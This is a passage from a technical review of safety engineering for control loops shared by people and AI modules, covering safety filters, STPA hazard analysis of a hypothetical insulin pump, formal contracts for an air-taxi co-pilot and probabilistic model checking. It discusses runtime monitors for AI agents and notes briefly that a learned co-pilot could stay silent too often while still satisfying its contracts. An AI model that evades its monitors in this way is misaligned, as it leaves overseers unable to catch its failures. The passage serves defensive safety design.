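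Interventions can also lead the other controllers to respond badly. A driver who feels the car brake for no visible reason may press the accelerator. An AI module that receives no signal that the filter is active may keep requesting more acceleration. Suppose the filter holds a car below its target speed for ten seconds because of an obstacle, and the module raises its requested acceleration by 0.3 m/s² every second. When the obstacle clears, the request is 3 m/s² higher than at the start and the car surges forward. The filter should therefore report each intervention to both the driver and the module.

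Even when every assumption usually holds, a worse AI module makes the loop less safe, because it relies on the filter more often:

rate of accidents = rate of interventions needed × probability that an intervention fails.

Suppose one intervention in 1,000 fails. The loop then has one accident in a million hours if the module needs the filter once in 1,000 hours, but one in 1,000 hours if it needs the filter every hour. The filter reduces the accident rate by the same factor in both cases, but only the first rate might be low enough for an aircraft. A poor module may also make each intervention more likely to fail by repeatedly taking the process to the edge of the safe set, where small errors in the model matter most.

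### Filters for AI agents

MilitarySpot calls Auto GCAS the most notable use of runtime assurance and describes an Air Force research team, started in 2020, that aims to assure AI-based control of aircraft and spacecraft in similar ways. Agents built on language models are harder to filter because many of their commands are choices between separate options. A filter can slightly reduce an acceleration, but it must either allow a command to open a circuit breaker, block it or replace it with an action that engineers have already checked.

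*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a 2026 review by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, covers AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It defines a trustworthy agent partly as one that stays within acceptable operational bounds, even when its goals conflict or its information is incomplete. In the review, evidence that an agent does this includes formal constraints, runtime monitors and fallback strategies.

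Practice falls short of that standard. In all four fields, Al-Refai and colleagues found that developers had seldom combined their agents with formal verification and runtime monitoring, that human oversight was inadequate, and that safety guarantees were missing for unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Until developers can supply such guarantees, it is sensible to keep an agent's authority within limits that a separate, simpler component can enforce. A grid operator could, for example, let an agent propose any schedule but send it to the equipment only after conventional software has checked the load on every line. If the check fails, the previous schedule would keep running. This fallback is safe only while the previous schedule still suits the grid, so the filter needs a time limit after which a dispatcher or another verified controller takes over.

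## Hazard analysis of the control structure

Before engineers can specify a safety filter, they have to find the hazards it should guard against. Many hazard analysis methods look for parts that could fail, but some accidents involve no failed part. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, describe one such accident, which did not involve AI. A Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012 with a soft touchdown in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines instead pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

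The handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and then for reasons a controller might give them.

### The four steps of STPA on an insulin loop

In a hypothetical control loop for a person with diabetes, an AI module reads a glucose sensor and proposes an insulin dose every five minutes. A pump controller checks that the dose is no more than 5 units and delivers it. The patient announces meals, and can override the AI module by ordering an extra dose or suspending the pump. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a related system under development in Canada, in which a learning algorithm sets the doses without the patient's involvement.

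#### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. For the Canadian system, Rismani and colleagues listed injury or death, reduced quality of life, lost efficiency and lost money. This example uses only injury or death.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The insulin loop has two main ones:

- H1: the patient has more active insulin than their glucose and food require.
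- H2: the patient has less active insulin than their glucose and food require.

H1 may do no harm if the patient is about to eat, but it can kill someone who is asleep. "The pump breaks" describes one possible cause of a hazard, so it would not count as a hazard itself. Analysts who start from causes tend to overlook some of them. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the patient must not have more active insulin than their glucose and food require".

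#### The control structure

Analysts then draw the controllers in order of authority, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In this loop the patient is at the top, followed by the AI module, the pump controller and the patient's blood glucose. For each controller, the analysts write down its responsibilities, the information it needs and the feedback that provides this information. The AI module has to correct high glucose, so it must track how much insulin is already active, which requires a report of every dose the pump delivers.

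Suppose the designers left out the report of doses that the AI module didn't propose, so the module counts only its own. A diagram of the control structure may make the missing arrow obvious.

The order of authority can depend on how people use a system. In another of their case studies, Rismani and colleagues examined an algorithm that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies. The algorithm nominally only gives advice, but the researchers treat it as a controller if doctors are required to use it.

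#### Unsafe control actions

A command can be unsafe in four ways: a controller withholds it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The analysts check each command for all four.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | AI module proposes no dose after the patient announces and eats a meal | H2 |
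| Given | AI module proposes a correction when enough insulin is already active | H1 |
| Wrong time | AI module proposes the meal dose two hours after the patient has eaten | H2, then H1 |
| Wrong duration | Patient keeps the pump suspended after glucose has recovered | H2 |

Every entry must state the context, because a command that was unsafe in all contexts would not be in the design. The context must be the patient's actual state, not what the controller believes it to be, since false beliefs are among the causes that analysts look for in the fourth step. Analysts also keep an entry when a safeguard already exists. The second row stays, for example, because the pump's limit of 5 units might be too high or might not work.

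Engineers can also turn such a table into a check that runs inside the device. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) formally defines an unsafe action as one that moves the system towards a hazard when carried out in the present state. Engineers and clinicians first use their knowledge to describe the contexts in which an action is unsafe, and software then refines these descriptions using simulated data.

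#### A loss scenario without a failure

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could occur. The second row of the table has a scenario in which every part meets its specification. In this scenario, one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L, and the target is 6 mmol/L.

1. The patient sees a reading of 14 and orders 4 units, as her training tells her to. The pump delivers them.
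2. Five minutes later the reading is still 14, because insulin takes much longer than that to act.
3. The AI module has no record of the patient's dose, so it also proposes 4 units.
4. The pump controller finds that 4 is below its limit of 5 and delivers the second dose.

The patient now has enough insulin to lower her glucose by 16, which is more than the whole reading, and is in serious danger unless she eats. The sensor was accurate, the AI module's arithmetic was right and the pump delivered what it should.

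The scenario leads to two requirements. The pump controller must report every delivered dose before the AI module makes its next proposal, and the controller's limit must apply to all active insulin instead of to each dose. With a total limit of 5 units, the pump would have delivered only 1 unit of the second 4-unit dose, and the patient's glucose would have fallen to about 4, at the edge of the safe range. But a limit that low would also block the dose for a large meal. Neither requirement covers insulin that the patient injects with a pen, so she also needs a way to report those injections to the AI module.

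Analysts also have to consider safe commands that do not take effect. If the tube to the patient is blocked, for example, the pump may record a dose that never reached her. Rismani and colleagues add scenarios in which an AI module's behaviour changes after retraining or an update. A limit that suited a cautious version of the module may be too high for a later version that proposes larger doses.

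### Comparison with failure-based methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail and the effect of each failure, such as a sensor that reads too high and causes an overdose. Fault tree analysis starts from the overdose and works back through AND and OR gates to the failures that could produce it. If an overdose requires both a false high reading, which happens on 1 day in 10,000, and a failed dose limit, which happens on 1 day in 1,000, the AND gate gives an overdose rate of 1 day in 10 million, provided that the two failures are independent.

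Both methods can easily miss the double dose because nothing has failed. An analyst who already suspected it could put "patient corrects" and "AI module corrects" under an AND gate, but multiplying their probabilities underestimates the risk because the patient and the AI module respond to the same reading. Suppose that glucose is high in 5% of hours, that the AI module always corrects it and that the patient corrects it half the time. The AI module then corrects in 5% of hours and the patient in 2.5%. Multiplying these gives 0.125%, but both correct in 2.5% of hours, which is twenty times as often.

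Leveson and Thomas trace such errors to the assumptions behind the older methods. One assumption is that feedback loops do not affect the parts, which is false for any control loop. These methods are still useful for hardware. An FMEA requires someone to consider every valve and wire, and a fault tree gives a failure rate that a regulator can compare with a target.

According to Leveson and Thomas, many evaluations have compared STPA with the older methods, and in all of them STPA found every scenario that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They give no figures, and they have a stake in the method because they developed it.

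Published comparisons of STPA with other methods give mixed results. In a 2015 experiment by Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, 21 students applied FMEA, fault trees and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. They identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but STPA took these beginners longer to apply. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared FMEA with STPA on a car's forward collision avoidance system and found that the two methods gave similar results.

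Students may not work like professional analysts, and one car system is a small sample. Counting findings also gives a trivial scenario the same weight as a fatal one. This evidence supports adding STPA to an FMEA when people and software interact closely, but it is too limited to justify dropping the FMEA.

### When several controllers act together

Standard STPA can find some problems between controllers. Kopeikin and colleagues give an example from an earlier analysis of a drone fleet, in which software proposes plans and an operator approves them. An approval is unsafe if it comes so late that the plan no longer fits the mission. One cause is that the software updates its plans too often, so the operator is always reviewing a new one.

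Analysts using standard STPA examine the commands of one controller at a time. Suppose that either the patient or the AI module can order the insulin for a meal. Either can safely leave the dose to the other, and the danger arises only if both do. An analyst could add "when the patient has not ordered a dose" to the context of the AI module's omission, but the procedure does not ensure that the analyst will consider this case.

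*Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014) presents an early extension for finding conflicts between automatic systems. The method starts from the table of unsafe control actions and guides the analyst towards pairs of controllers that may conflict. Its first use, on three driver assistance systems, revealed conflicts that would have prevented them from working together on the road.

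#### Nine dynamics of collaboration

STPA-Teaming covers teams of people and machines more generally, including the gaps, overlaps, faulty transfers and mismatches in authority described earlier. It uses nine collaborative dynamics, which are ways controllers depend on one another. The examples below use a hypothetical version of the insulin loop in which a parent can also control the pump through a phone.

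| Dynamic | What happens | In the insulin loop |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their beliefs consistent | Patient and AI module both expect a meal at seven |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers exchange information without giving orders | Patient and parent agree who will handle a high reading |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller completes another's loop | Patient supplies a finger-prick reading when the sensor drops out |
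| Shared authority | Several controllers can give the same command | Patient, parent and AI module can all order a dose |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands a task to another | Patient takes over dosing while a new sensor warms up |
| Dynamic authority | What each controller may do changes | AI module may give larger doses by day than at night |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who outranks whom changes | Parent can overrule the patient during illness |
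| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | Parent logs in |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links appear or disappear | Phone loses contact with the pump |

The survey of 101 aerospace interactions classified them by these dynamics and by seven structural features, such as whether the controllers are peers and whether their designers developed them together. In one interaction, the collision avoidance computers of two aircraft coordinate manoeuvres while both crews and air traffic control also give commands. Systems not yet in service showed more dynamics, which may partly be due to how the researchers found those systems. According to Neogi and colleagues, most came from the literature on teaming, where a proposed system is likely to appear because its designers want it to behave like a team.

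#### Unsafe combinations and how to contain them

In STPA-Teaming, analysts look for unsafe combinations of commands. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If the patient and the AI module can each give a meal dose and suspend the pump, one combination is that neither gives the dose and neither suspends the pump. Kopeikin and colleagues count eight more combinations based on which controller starts or ends its command first. For example, the AI module might start a large dose just before the patient ends a suspension that she had intended in place of that dose.

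The number of combinations grows quickly, since n controllers and m commands give 2ⁿᵐ. If the patient, the parent and the AI module can each order a meal dose, a correction or a suspension, there are 512 combinations, even without considering timing. Kopeikin and colleagues have an algorithm that manages this growth and automates part of the search.

The algorithm relies on abstraction, ignoring some details at first. In the insulin loop, an analyst could begin by asking only whether nobody, one controller or several controllers give each command, which leaves 3³ = 27 combinations. If "several controllers order a correction" is hazardous, the analyst then works out which controllers those could be. Distinguishing only "somebody" from "nobody" would reduce the number of combinations to eight, but two controllers ordering the same correction would look the same as one, and the analyst would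 miss the double dose.

For each unsafe combination, the analysts work out how every controller could have reached its decision and which of the nine dynamics contributed. Suppose an update lets the AI module detect meals from rising glucose, and the patient stops announcing them, but the module still requires an announcement before it gives a full meal dose. This is a failure of cognitive alignment, because the patient believes the module will cover the meal. Showing the patient the prompt "Are you eating?" when glucose rises would address this cause. An analyst who examined only the dose calculation could overlook the cause.

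#### The crewed-uncrewed case study

In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin (2024) tested STPA-Teaming on a crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones. The human pilot and the uncrewed aircraft share mission tasks, so the safety of a command from one depends on what the others are doing. The analysis identified causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

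This comparison is more useful than one between analyses of different systems, but a second analysis often finds something new whatever the method, because people understand the system better by then. A fairer test would give two equally experienced teams the same system and the same number of hours, with only one team using the extension.

#### STPA-Coordination and STPA+

STPA-Coordination extends STPA with nine elements of coordination that analysts use to generate loss scenarios. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* describes its use in a Norwegian certification programme for missions with several drones. Observers had seen degraded communication, unclear roles and mismatches between the operators' and the drones' goals. The analysts turned the loss scenarios into design constraints and simulator training exercises for the operators.

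STPA+, from a group at Iowa State University, prepares a system for formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical model of the design. This check cannot reveal a dangerous situation that the model leaves out. STPA+ therefore provides three methods for finding omissions, which deal with wrongly defined safety constraints, poorly constrained process models and inadequately designed controllers. In the insulin loop, a proof that the AI module never exceeds its dose limit would not rule out the double dose if the model omitted manual doses.

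### Tracing failures between two decision loops

STPA starts from losses and works towards their causes. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) starts instead from each message between a person and an AI module. It models both as repeating a cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. When one acts, for example by displaying a recommendation, the other has to observe it.

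The method has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Use general lists of questions to find ways in which each exchange could fail.
4. Rewrite those failures in terms of the particular application.
5. Trace each failure upstream to its causes and downstream to its effects.

One list covers the operator's intent, meaning whether they use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or do not use it at all. The other list covers the machine's output.

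| Property | Question about the machine |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output for a typical input? |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a persistent pattern? |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? |
| Stability | How much does the output change after a small change in the input? |
| Uncertainty | Does the machine take account of uncertain inputs and report its own confidence? |
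| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the operating conditions? |

An AI module can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. For example, a module that is right 99% of the time is accurate, but if all its errors concern one type of aircraft, it is also biased, which its average accuracy doesn't show.

#### A late recommendation in air traffic control

Larwood and colleagues apply the method to a hypothetical AI module that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example, though it involved no such module. A Boeing 787 had declared a fuel emergency, and a busy controller missed an opportunity to let it land earlier.

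In the example, a pilot asks to make an unplanned landing. The air traffic controller and the AI module each work out where to fit the landing in, and the controller chooses between the two plans. The analysis traces a failure in which the controller cannot understand the AI module's recommendation in time.

The analysis identifies two possible upstream causes. The traffic may be at the edge of the conditions the AI module was designed for, which is a robustness problem, or the recommended sequence may keep changing after small changes in the data, which is a stability problem. Downstream, the time spent reading the recommendation cancels its benefit. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the AI module or accept its recommendations without understanding them.

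The trace shows where a remedy could go. Suppose two sequences would cause total delays of about 30 and 31 minutes, and each estimate fluctuates by up to 2 minutes. The recommendation could switch back and forth several times while the controller is reading it. If the module changes its recommendation only when the new sequence is more than 5 minutes better, these fluctuations cannot cause a switch. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance and giving a warning near the edge of the operating conditions, though they admit that the edge may be hard to detect.

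They do not claim that their lists are complete, and they offer no fixed procedure for the tracing. They have not tested whether analysts find more hazards with the method. The method does not begin with losses, so, like an FMEA, it can produce a long list of failures that hardly matter. But its questions about AI are more specific than those in standard STPA, so analysts could use them in the fourth step of STPA to explain why an AI module might give an unsafe command.

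### Experience, probabilities and completeness

The quality of an STPA depends heavily on who does it. Someone who has lived with diabetes would probably think of the insulin pen, while a software engineer might not. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, note that the method is laborious and that software developers often lack the experience for it. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to help analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. For 20 groups of stakeholders, the model helped produce 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they reduced to 50 under human supervision. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

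These numbers suggest that candidate hazards are now easy to generate and that the difficult part is judging them. Fifty hazards is also far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend as manageable, although Hong and colleagues deliberately included minor harms. They did not compare the list with one written by experienced analysts, so the experiment cannot show what the language model missed. For an insulin pump, a long list could even do harm if reviewers tired before reaching the double-dose hazard.

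Critics also object that STPA gives no probabilities. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021) replies that risk matrices, which rank hazards by likelihood and severity, overlook any hazard that nobody can quantify. That is a good reason to search for hazards before trying to quantify them, but a manufacturer with money for three changes still has to choose among thirty scenarios. Analysts can rank the scenarios by the severity of the loss and measure how often the conditions for the worst ones occur. For the double dose, pump records would show how often patients order a correction within an hour of a correction by the AI module.

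A more basic limitation is that nobody can prove that an STPA is complete. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but analysts can still leave out a hazard, a context or a cause. Five yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether she is asleep or has just exercised, give 32 contexts, so each command needs up to 128 checks across the four types. A sixth fact would double that number.

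Two teams working separately can estimate how many scenarios they have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so if it also found about half of all scenarios, there are about 60 in total. Together the teams found 50, so about 10 are still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because some scenarios are hard for both teams to think of. A second team that includes a patient, a nurse and a pump engineer is therefore likely to add more scenarios than a second team of software engineers.

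## Formal models and simulation of the whole loop

Hazard analysis lists commands that would be dangerous in some situation. A mathematical model of the loop can then show whether a particular design allows them. Software can search the model for sequences of events that analysts might not think to try, but the model has to include the operator as well as the machine. There are four common ways to represent the operator, each suited to different questions.

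| Kind of model | How the operator appears | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state model | Beliefs, with rules for changing them | Can the operator's belief ever differ from the machine's mode? |
| Contracts | Guaranteed responses | Does the team meet its requirements if every member does its part? |
| Probabilistic model | A probability for each action | How likely is a violation? |
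| Simulation of work | Tasks that take time and information | When does work pile up, and which checks come too late? |

### Searching for mode confusion

A finite-state model is a list of possible states with rules for moving between them. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) builds one model of the machine and another of the operator's beliefs, and runs both on the same events. Software called a model checker then tries different orders of events until the two models no longer match or it has examined every reachable state.

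His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators, with no AI involved. One captain was climbing to 5,000 feet in an MD-88. Setting that altitude had armed the capture function, which levels the aircraft off. Shortly after 4,000 feet the autopilot prepared to level off, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain selected a faster climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and nothing was now armed to start it again. The only warning was that a word disappeared from a display. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500, after the captain intervened.

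Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables. One is the pitch mode, which can be climbing at a set rate, climbing at a set airspeed, levelling off or holding altitude. The other is whether capture is armed. A single variable describes the pilot's belief, namely whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. Pressing the capture button turns this expectation on, and only pressing it again or reaching the altitude turns it off. The actual altitude and speed are left out because only changes of mode matter here. Belief and machine agree when

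pilot expects a level-off = (capture is armed OR pitch mode is levelling off).

The model checker needed about a quarter of a second on a 1990s computer to find a sequence that breaks this rule:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Aircraft will level off | Pilot expects it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Set climb rate | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Set climb rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
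| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | Set climb rate | No | No | Yes |

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining a specification by hand, and they suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby added their repair to the model, the checker found a new disagreement. Selecting altitude hold now disarmed capture, although the pilot still expected it to work later. Rushby reversed that part of the repair, and the checker found another disagreement. If the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off, she would believe she had cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After Rushby changed the model to ignore the button during that phase, the checker found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states.

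An engineer could check seven states on paper, but the manual analysis still missed the problem with altitude hold. Model checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states.

Rushby also models a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that can reverse her belief at any moment, which produces many disagreements. He then adds a light that is on whenever capture is armed, and has the pilot look at it before each action. With the light and the repaired design, her belief is correct after every action. The model cannot show whether a busy pilot would look at the light.

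His model allows some physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before coming near it. A design with no errors in this larger set of sequences also has none in the real ones, so the conclusion still holds, although the impossible sequences cause an occasional false alarm. Engineers can use the same approach to include an AI module without modelling how it works. For example, they could let a car's sign reader output any speed limit at any time and check whether the driver can ever be wrong about the set speed.

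The method needs only a plausible belief, not a particular pilot's. Rushby suggests taking it from the instruction manual or from an aircraft the pilots already know. Either source would have been revealing for the Boeing 737 MAX. The manuals did not mention MCAS, so a model based on them could have diverged from the aircraft's behavior as soon as MCAS activated.

Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, because he meant only to demonstrate the method. Another early paper, *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999), applied the method to a flight guidance system.

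### Contracts between components

Searching every combined state of a loop becomes impractical as the loop grows. For example, ten components with ten states each have up to ten billion combined states. Contracts reduce the work by letting engineers reason about what each component guarantees without looking inside it. A contract pairs an assumption about the component's inputs with a guarantee about its output that holds as long as the assumption does.

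Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives a small example with three components:

- A assumes that its input is below 20 and guarantees an output below twice the input.
- B assumes that its input is below 20 and guarantees an output below the input plus 15.
- C assumes nothing and adds its two inputs.

The designer wants the whole system to output less than 50 whenever its input is below 10. Suppose all values are whole numbers, A passes its output to B, and C adds the outputs of A and B. The system's input is then at most 9, so A outputs at most 17. This satisfies B's assumption, so B outputs at most 31. C therefore outputs at most 48, which meets the requirement.

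If the system accepted inputs up to 14, A could output 27. That would violate B's assumption, and B could then output anything without breaking its contract. The result also depends on the values being whole numbers. If fractions were possible, an input of 9.9 would allow A to output 19.7 and B 34.6, for a total of 54.3. A checker would detect this dependence, which an engineer could easily overlook.

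In a control loop, each component's inputs depend on the outputs of the others, so engineers work forward in time to avoid circular reasoning. They show that if every assumption has held up to now, every guarantee holds now, and that these guarantees satisfy the assumptions at the next step.

### A contract for a pilot

The AHMIIAS project, which built the air-taxi co-pilot described earlier, wrote contracts for both the co-pilot and its pilot. Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the components and their connections in AADL, a standard language for embedded systems, and added the contracts with the AGREE tool. Their model contains the pilot, the co-pilot, three position sensors and a weight-on-wheels sensor.

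The co-pilot treats a position sensor as reliable if it roughly agrees with at least one of the others. It recommends a replacement when the sensor in use becomes unreliable, but guarantees to switch only if the pilot agrees and a reliable sensor is available. The pilot's contract requires her to answer "agree" or "disagree" one step after the co-pilot reports an unreliable sensor.

Given these contracts, the researchers proved nine properties of the team. One is that the sensor in use does not change if the pilot disagrees with the co-pilot. Another is that the aircraft keeps using an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available at the previous step.

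Four of the nine properties are less informative than the rest. One is that the pilot responds to alerts, which repeats her contract. The other three are that no sensor can be the only reliable one, which follows from defining reliability by agreement between sensors. As with any majority vote, two sensors that are wrong in the same way can outvote the correct one, and the proofs cannot reveal this.

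Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose requirements on a person. They treat the pilot's contract as an expectation that engineers can test in a simulator or, in some cases, enforce through the display. For example, the display could disable the abort-landing button when the aircraft is not landing.

#### Checking the co-pilot itself

The team proof also assumes that the co-pilot's software satisfies its contract. To check this, the researchers automatically translated the software's rules into the language of nuXmv, another model checker. They ran 24 queries on the scenario with an unreliable sensor and 26 on the scenario with an aborted landing. One query confirmed that the co-pilot does not change sensors until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees.

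Formal checking and simulation together produced nine findings. Five were design errors in the co-pilot, two were translation errors, and one was an error in the co-pilot's requirements. The ninth concerned the pilot's contract, under which she chose a landing option one step too late. In the most important design error, the co-pilot recommended a replacement sensor without first checking whether it was reliable. Its contract required that check, so the proof about the team had relied on a guarantee that the software did not provide.

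A variable declared with the wrong type also made the checker confirm properties that should have failed. Engineers can guard against this by including a few properties they know to be false. If the checker confirms those, something is wrong with the model.

The two levels also did not match exactly. The researchers had designed the co-pilot in parallel with the contracts, and its design did not represent a recommended sensor, although the contracts referred to one. They therefore checked the closest equivalent of each requirement, so what they proved about the software does not fully correspond to what they proved about the team.

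#### When the pilot does not answer

In later work on the project, Ganeriwala and colleagues dropped the assumption that the pilot always answers. Two requirements then failed. One was the requirement that she answer, which fails by definition. The other was the limit on using an unreliable sensor, and the checker needed only two steps to break it:

1. The sensor in use becomes unreliable, and a reliable one is available. The pilot does not answer.
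2. The pilot still has not answered, so the aircraft keeps using the unreliable sensor.

The later co-pilot can switch sensors by itself if the pilot has not answered within five seconds, subject to a limit on the error. This helps when she is incapacitated but shifts some authority to the machine. If she disagrees but takes six seconds to say so, the co-pilot may already have switched. The designers must decide whether a late "disagree" should reverse the change.

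Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team also analysed delayed responses, and proved the requirements again after adding the function that learns when to alert the pilot. Those contracts cover the exchange of alerts and answers, but Ganeriwala and colleagues note that the contracts do not represent how an answer changes the likelihood of future alerts, so a co-pilot that had learned to stay silent too often could still satisfy them.

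### Calculating the probability of a violation

The AHMIIAS proofs treat a pilot who misses one alert in a million the same as one who misses half of them. Probabilistic model checking can distinguish the two because it assigns a probability to each possible next state and calculates how likely the whole system is to satisfy a requirement.

Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, apply it to a driver behind another car on a motorway. Their driver model uses ACT-R, a framework for simulating human perception, memory and movement, including their limits. One part of the model steers and adjusts speed, another keeps track of surrounding vehicles, and a third decides whether to change lanes. In the right-hand lane, the probability of moving left to overtake is

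P(change lane) = e^(−αt),

where t is the time gap to the car ahead and α describes the driver. A smaller gap makes a change more likely. The model also adds random error to the driver's judgement of distance.

Eiras and colleagues compute each lane change in advance and treat it as a single step, because dividing the road into a fine grid would create too many states to check. They record any collision or other relevant event during the lane change, and they assume the other car moves predictably. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. The tool PRISM can check this model against requirements such as "the probability of ever coming closer than the safe distance is below 0.001".

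A much smaller example with invented figures shows the calculation. Suppose a driver with α = 0.7 is catching up with a slow lorry and decides whether to change lanes at gaps of 3, 2 and 1 seconds. If she stays in her lane all three times, she comes too close. The probability of this is

(1 − e^(−2.1)) × (1 − e^(−1.4)) × (1 − e^(−0.7)) ≈ 0.88 × 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 0.33,

so the requirement fails by a wide margin.

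Eiras and colleagues then add an assistance system that can make suggestions or slightly adjust the driver's steering and acceleration. Because the system has choices, the Markov chain becomes a Markov decision process, and software can look for the choices most likely to meet the requirement. In the lorry example, a suggestion that doubled the chance of a lane change at the 2-second gap would reduce the risk from 33% to about 22%.

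Such a result holds only while the driver behaves as the model describes. If α is fixed, the model leaves out the possibility that she pays less attention to traffic after a few months with a helpful assistant.

### Simulating a day's work

Operators also have to fit their responses around other work. The Penn State delivery simulation described earlier models this. In it, five aircraft make 60 flights on 30 missions, and one aircraft has a failing battery. The software represents each task by the information it needs and when it is due, separately from the person or machine that performs it, so the researchers could reassign tasks without rebuilding the model.

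The simulation software created monitoring tasks as it ran, rather than following a fixed schedule of checks. Whenever one agent had authority over an action and another was responsible for its outcome, the software gave the responsible agent a monitoring task. The researchers compared basic, full and extended forms of monitoring, and counted both correct detections and false alarms.

None of these forms was perfect, partly because the agent doing the check did not always have the right information at the right time. Neogi and colleagues add that measured accuracy depends on the standard used. Checking whether an aircraft can complete its flight may give a different result from checking whether the operation matches an idealised model.

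Even with timely information, there is a trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. Suppose that a healthy battery should show 50% charge before a flight and a failing one 40%, and that reading errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An alarm that sounds below 45% would miss the failing battery on 16% of its flights. If the four healthy aircraft make a total of 48 flights a day, it would also cause about eight false alarms a day. Raising the alarm threshold to 47.5% would reduce the misses to 7% but nearly double the false alarms to about 15 a day, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

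Neogi and colleagues give no figures for the extra workload or the extra information the agents had to exchange, so it is hard to judge whether the fuller forms of monitoring were worthwhile. In a real service, a two-minute check before each of 60 flights would add two hours of work a day. An operator could manage this if departures were evenly spaced, but five aircraft leaving together would need ten minutes of checks at once.

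The number of drones may be a poor measure of this workload. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) modelled a pilot supervising a large fleet of delivery drones over a city. Fleet size had only a small effect on workload, and the mental and visual demands of particular tasks seemed to matter more. A company that limited only the number of drones per pilot could therefore still overload its pilots.

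Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) reports Pritchett's argument that aviation makes people responsible for watching for rare failures, which they are fundamentally bad at. In her group's simulation, even agents that could not get bored monitored imperfectly, which suggests that more attentive people would solve only part of the problem.

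### Is the model of the operator good enough?

The main objection to all these methods is that their results apply only to people who behave as the model assumes. Pritchett points out that pilots' experience and the order of events affect whether pilots follow a collision avoidance system's instructions. A contract that specifies only that "the pilot answers" includes neither factor. A formal proof may even do harm if its precision leads a regulator to overlook a doubtful assumption about people.

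#### Worst cases and sensitivity

Engineers do not need a model of the operator's behaviour if they can show that the loop is safe for every action she could take. This works for some requirements, such as a pump never exceeding its dose limit, whatever anyone presses. It rarely works for a whole car, because a driver who can do anything can steer into a wall. Bajcsy and Fisac's safety filter, described earlier, therefore guards only against a set of plausible actions.

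A less extreme approach is to give each probability a range. Suppose an air taxi can safely use a failing sensor for three steps, and that the pilot answers an alert with a probability of at least 60% at each step. The probability that she misses all three steps is then at most

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

If the requirement is 1%, the engineers can work backwards to find that the pilot must respond at least 79% of the time at each step. This specific figure, which they can test in a simulator, is more useful than a general expectation that pilots will respond.

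This calculation treats the three steps as independent, but a pilot who is too busy to answer at one step is probably still busy at the next. If she cannot answer at all in 2% of cases, the risk cannot fall below 2%, however promptly she responds the rest of the time. Engineers therefore need to vary the structure of the model as well as its numbers.

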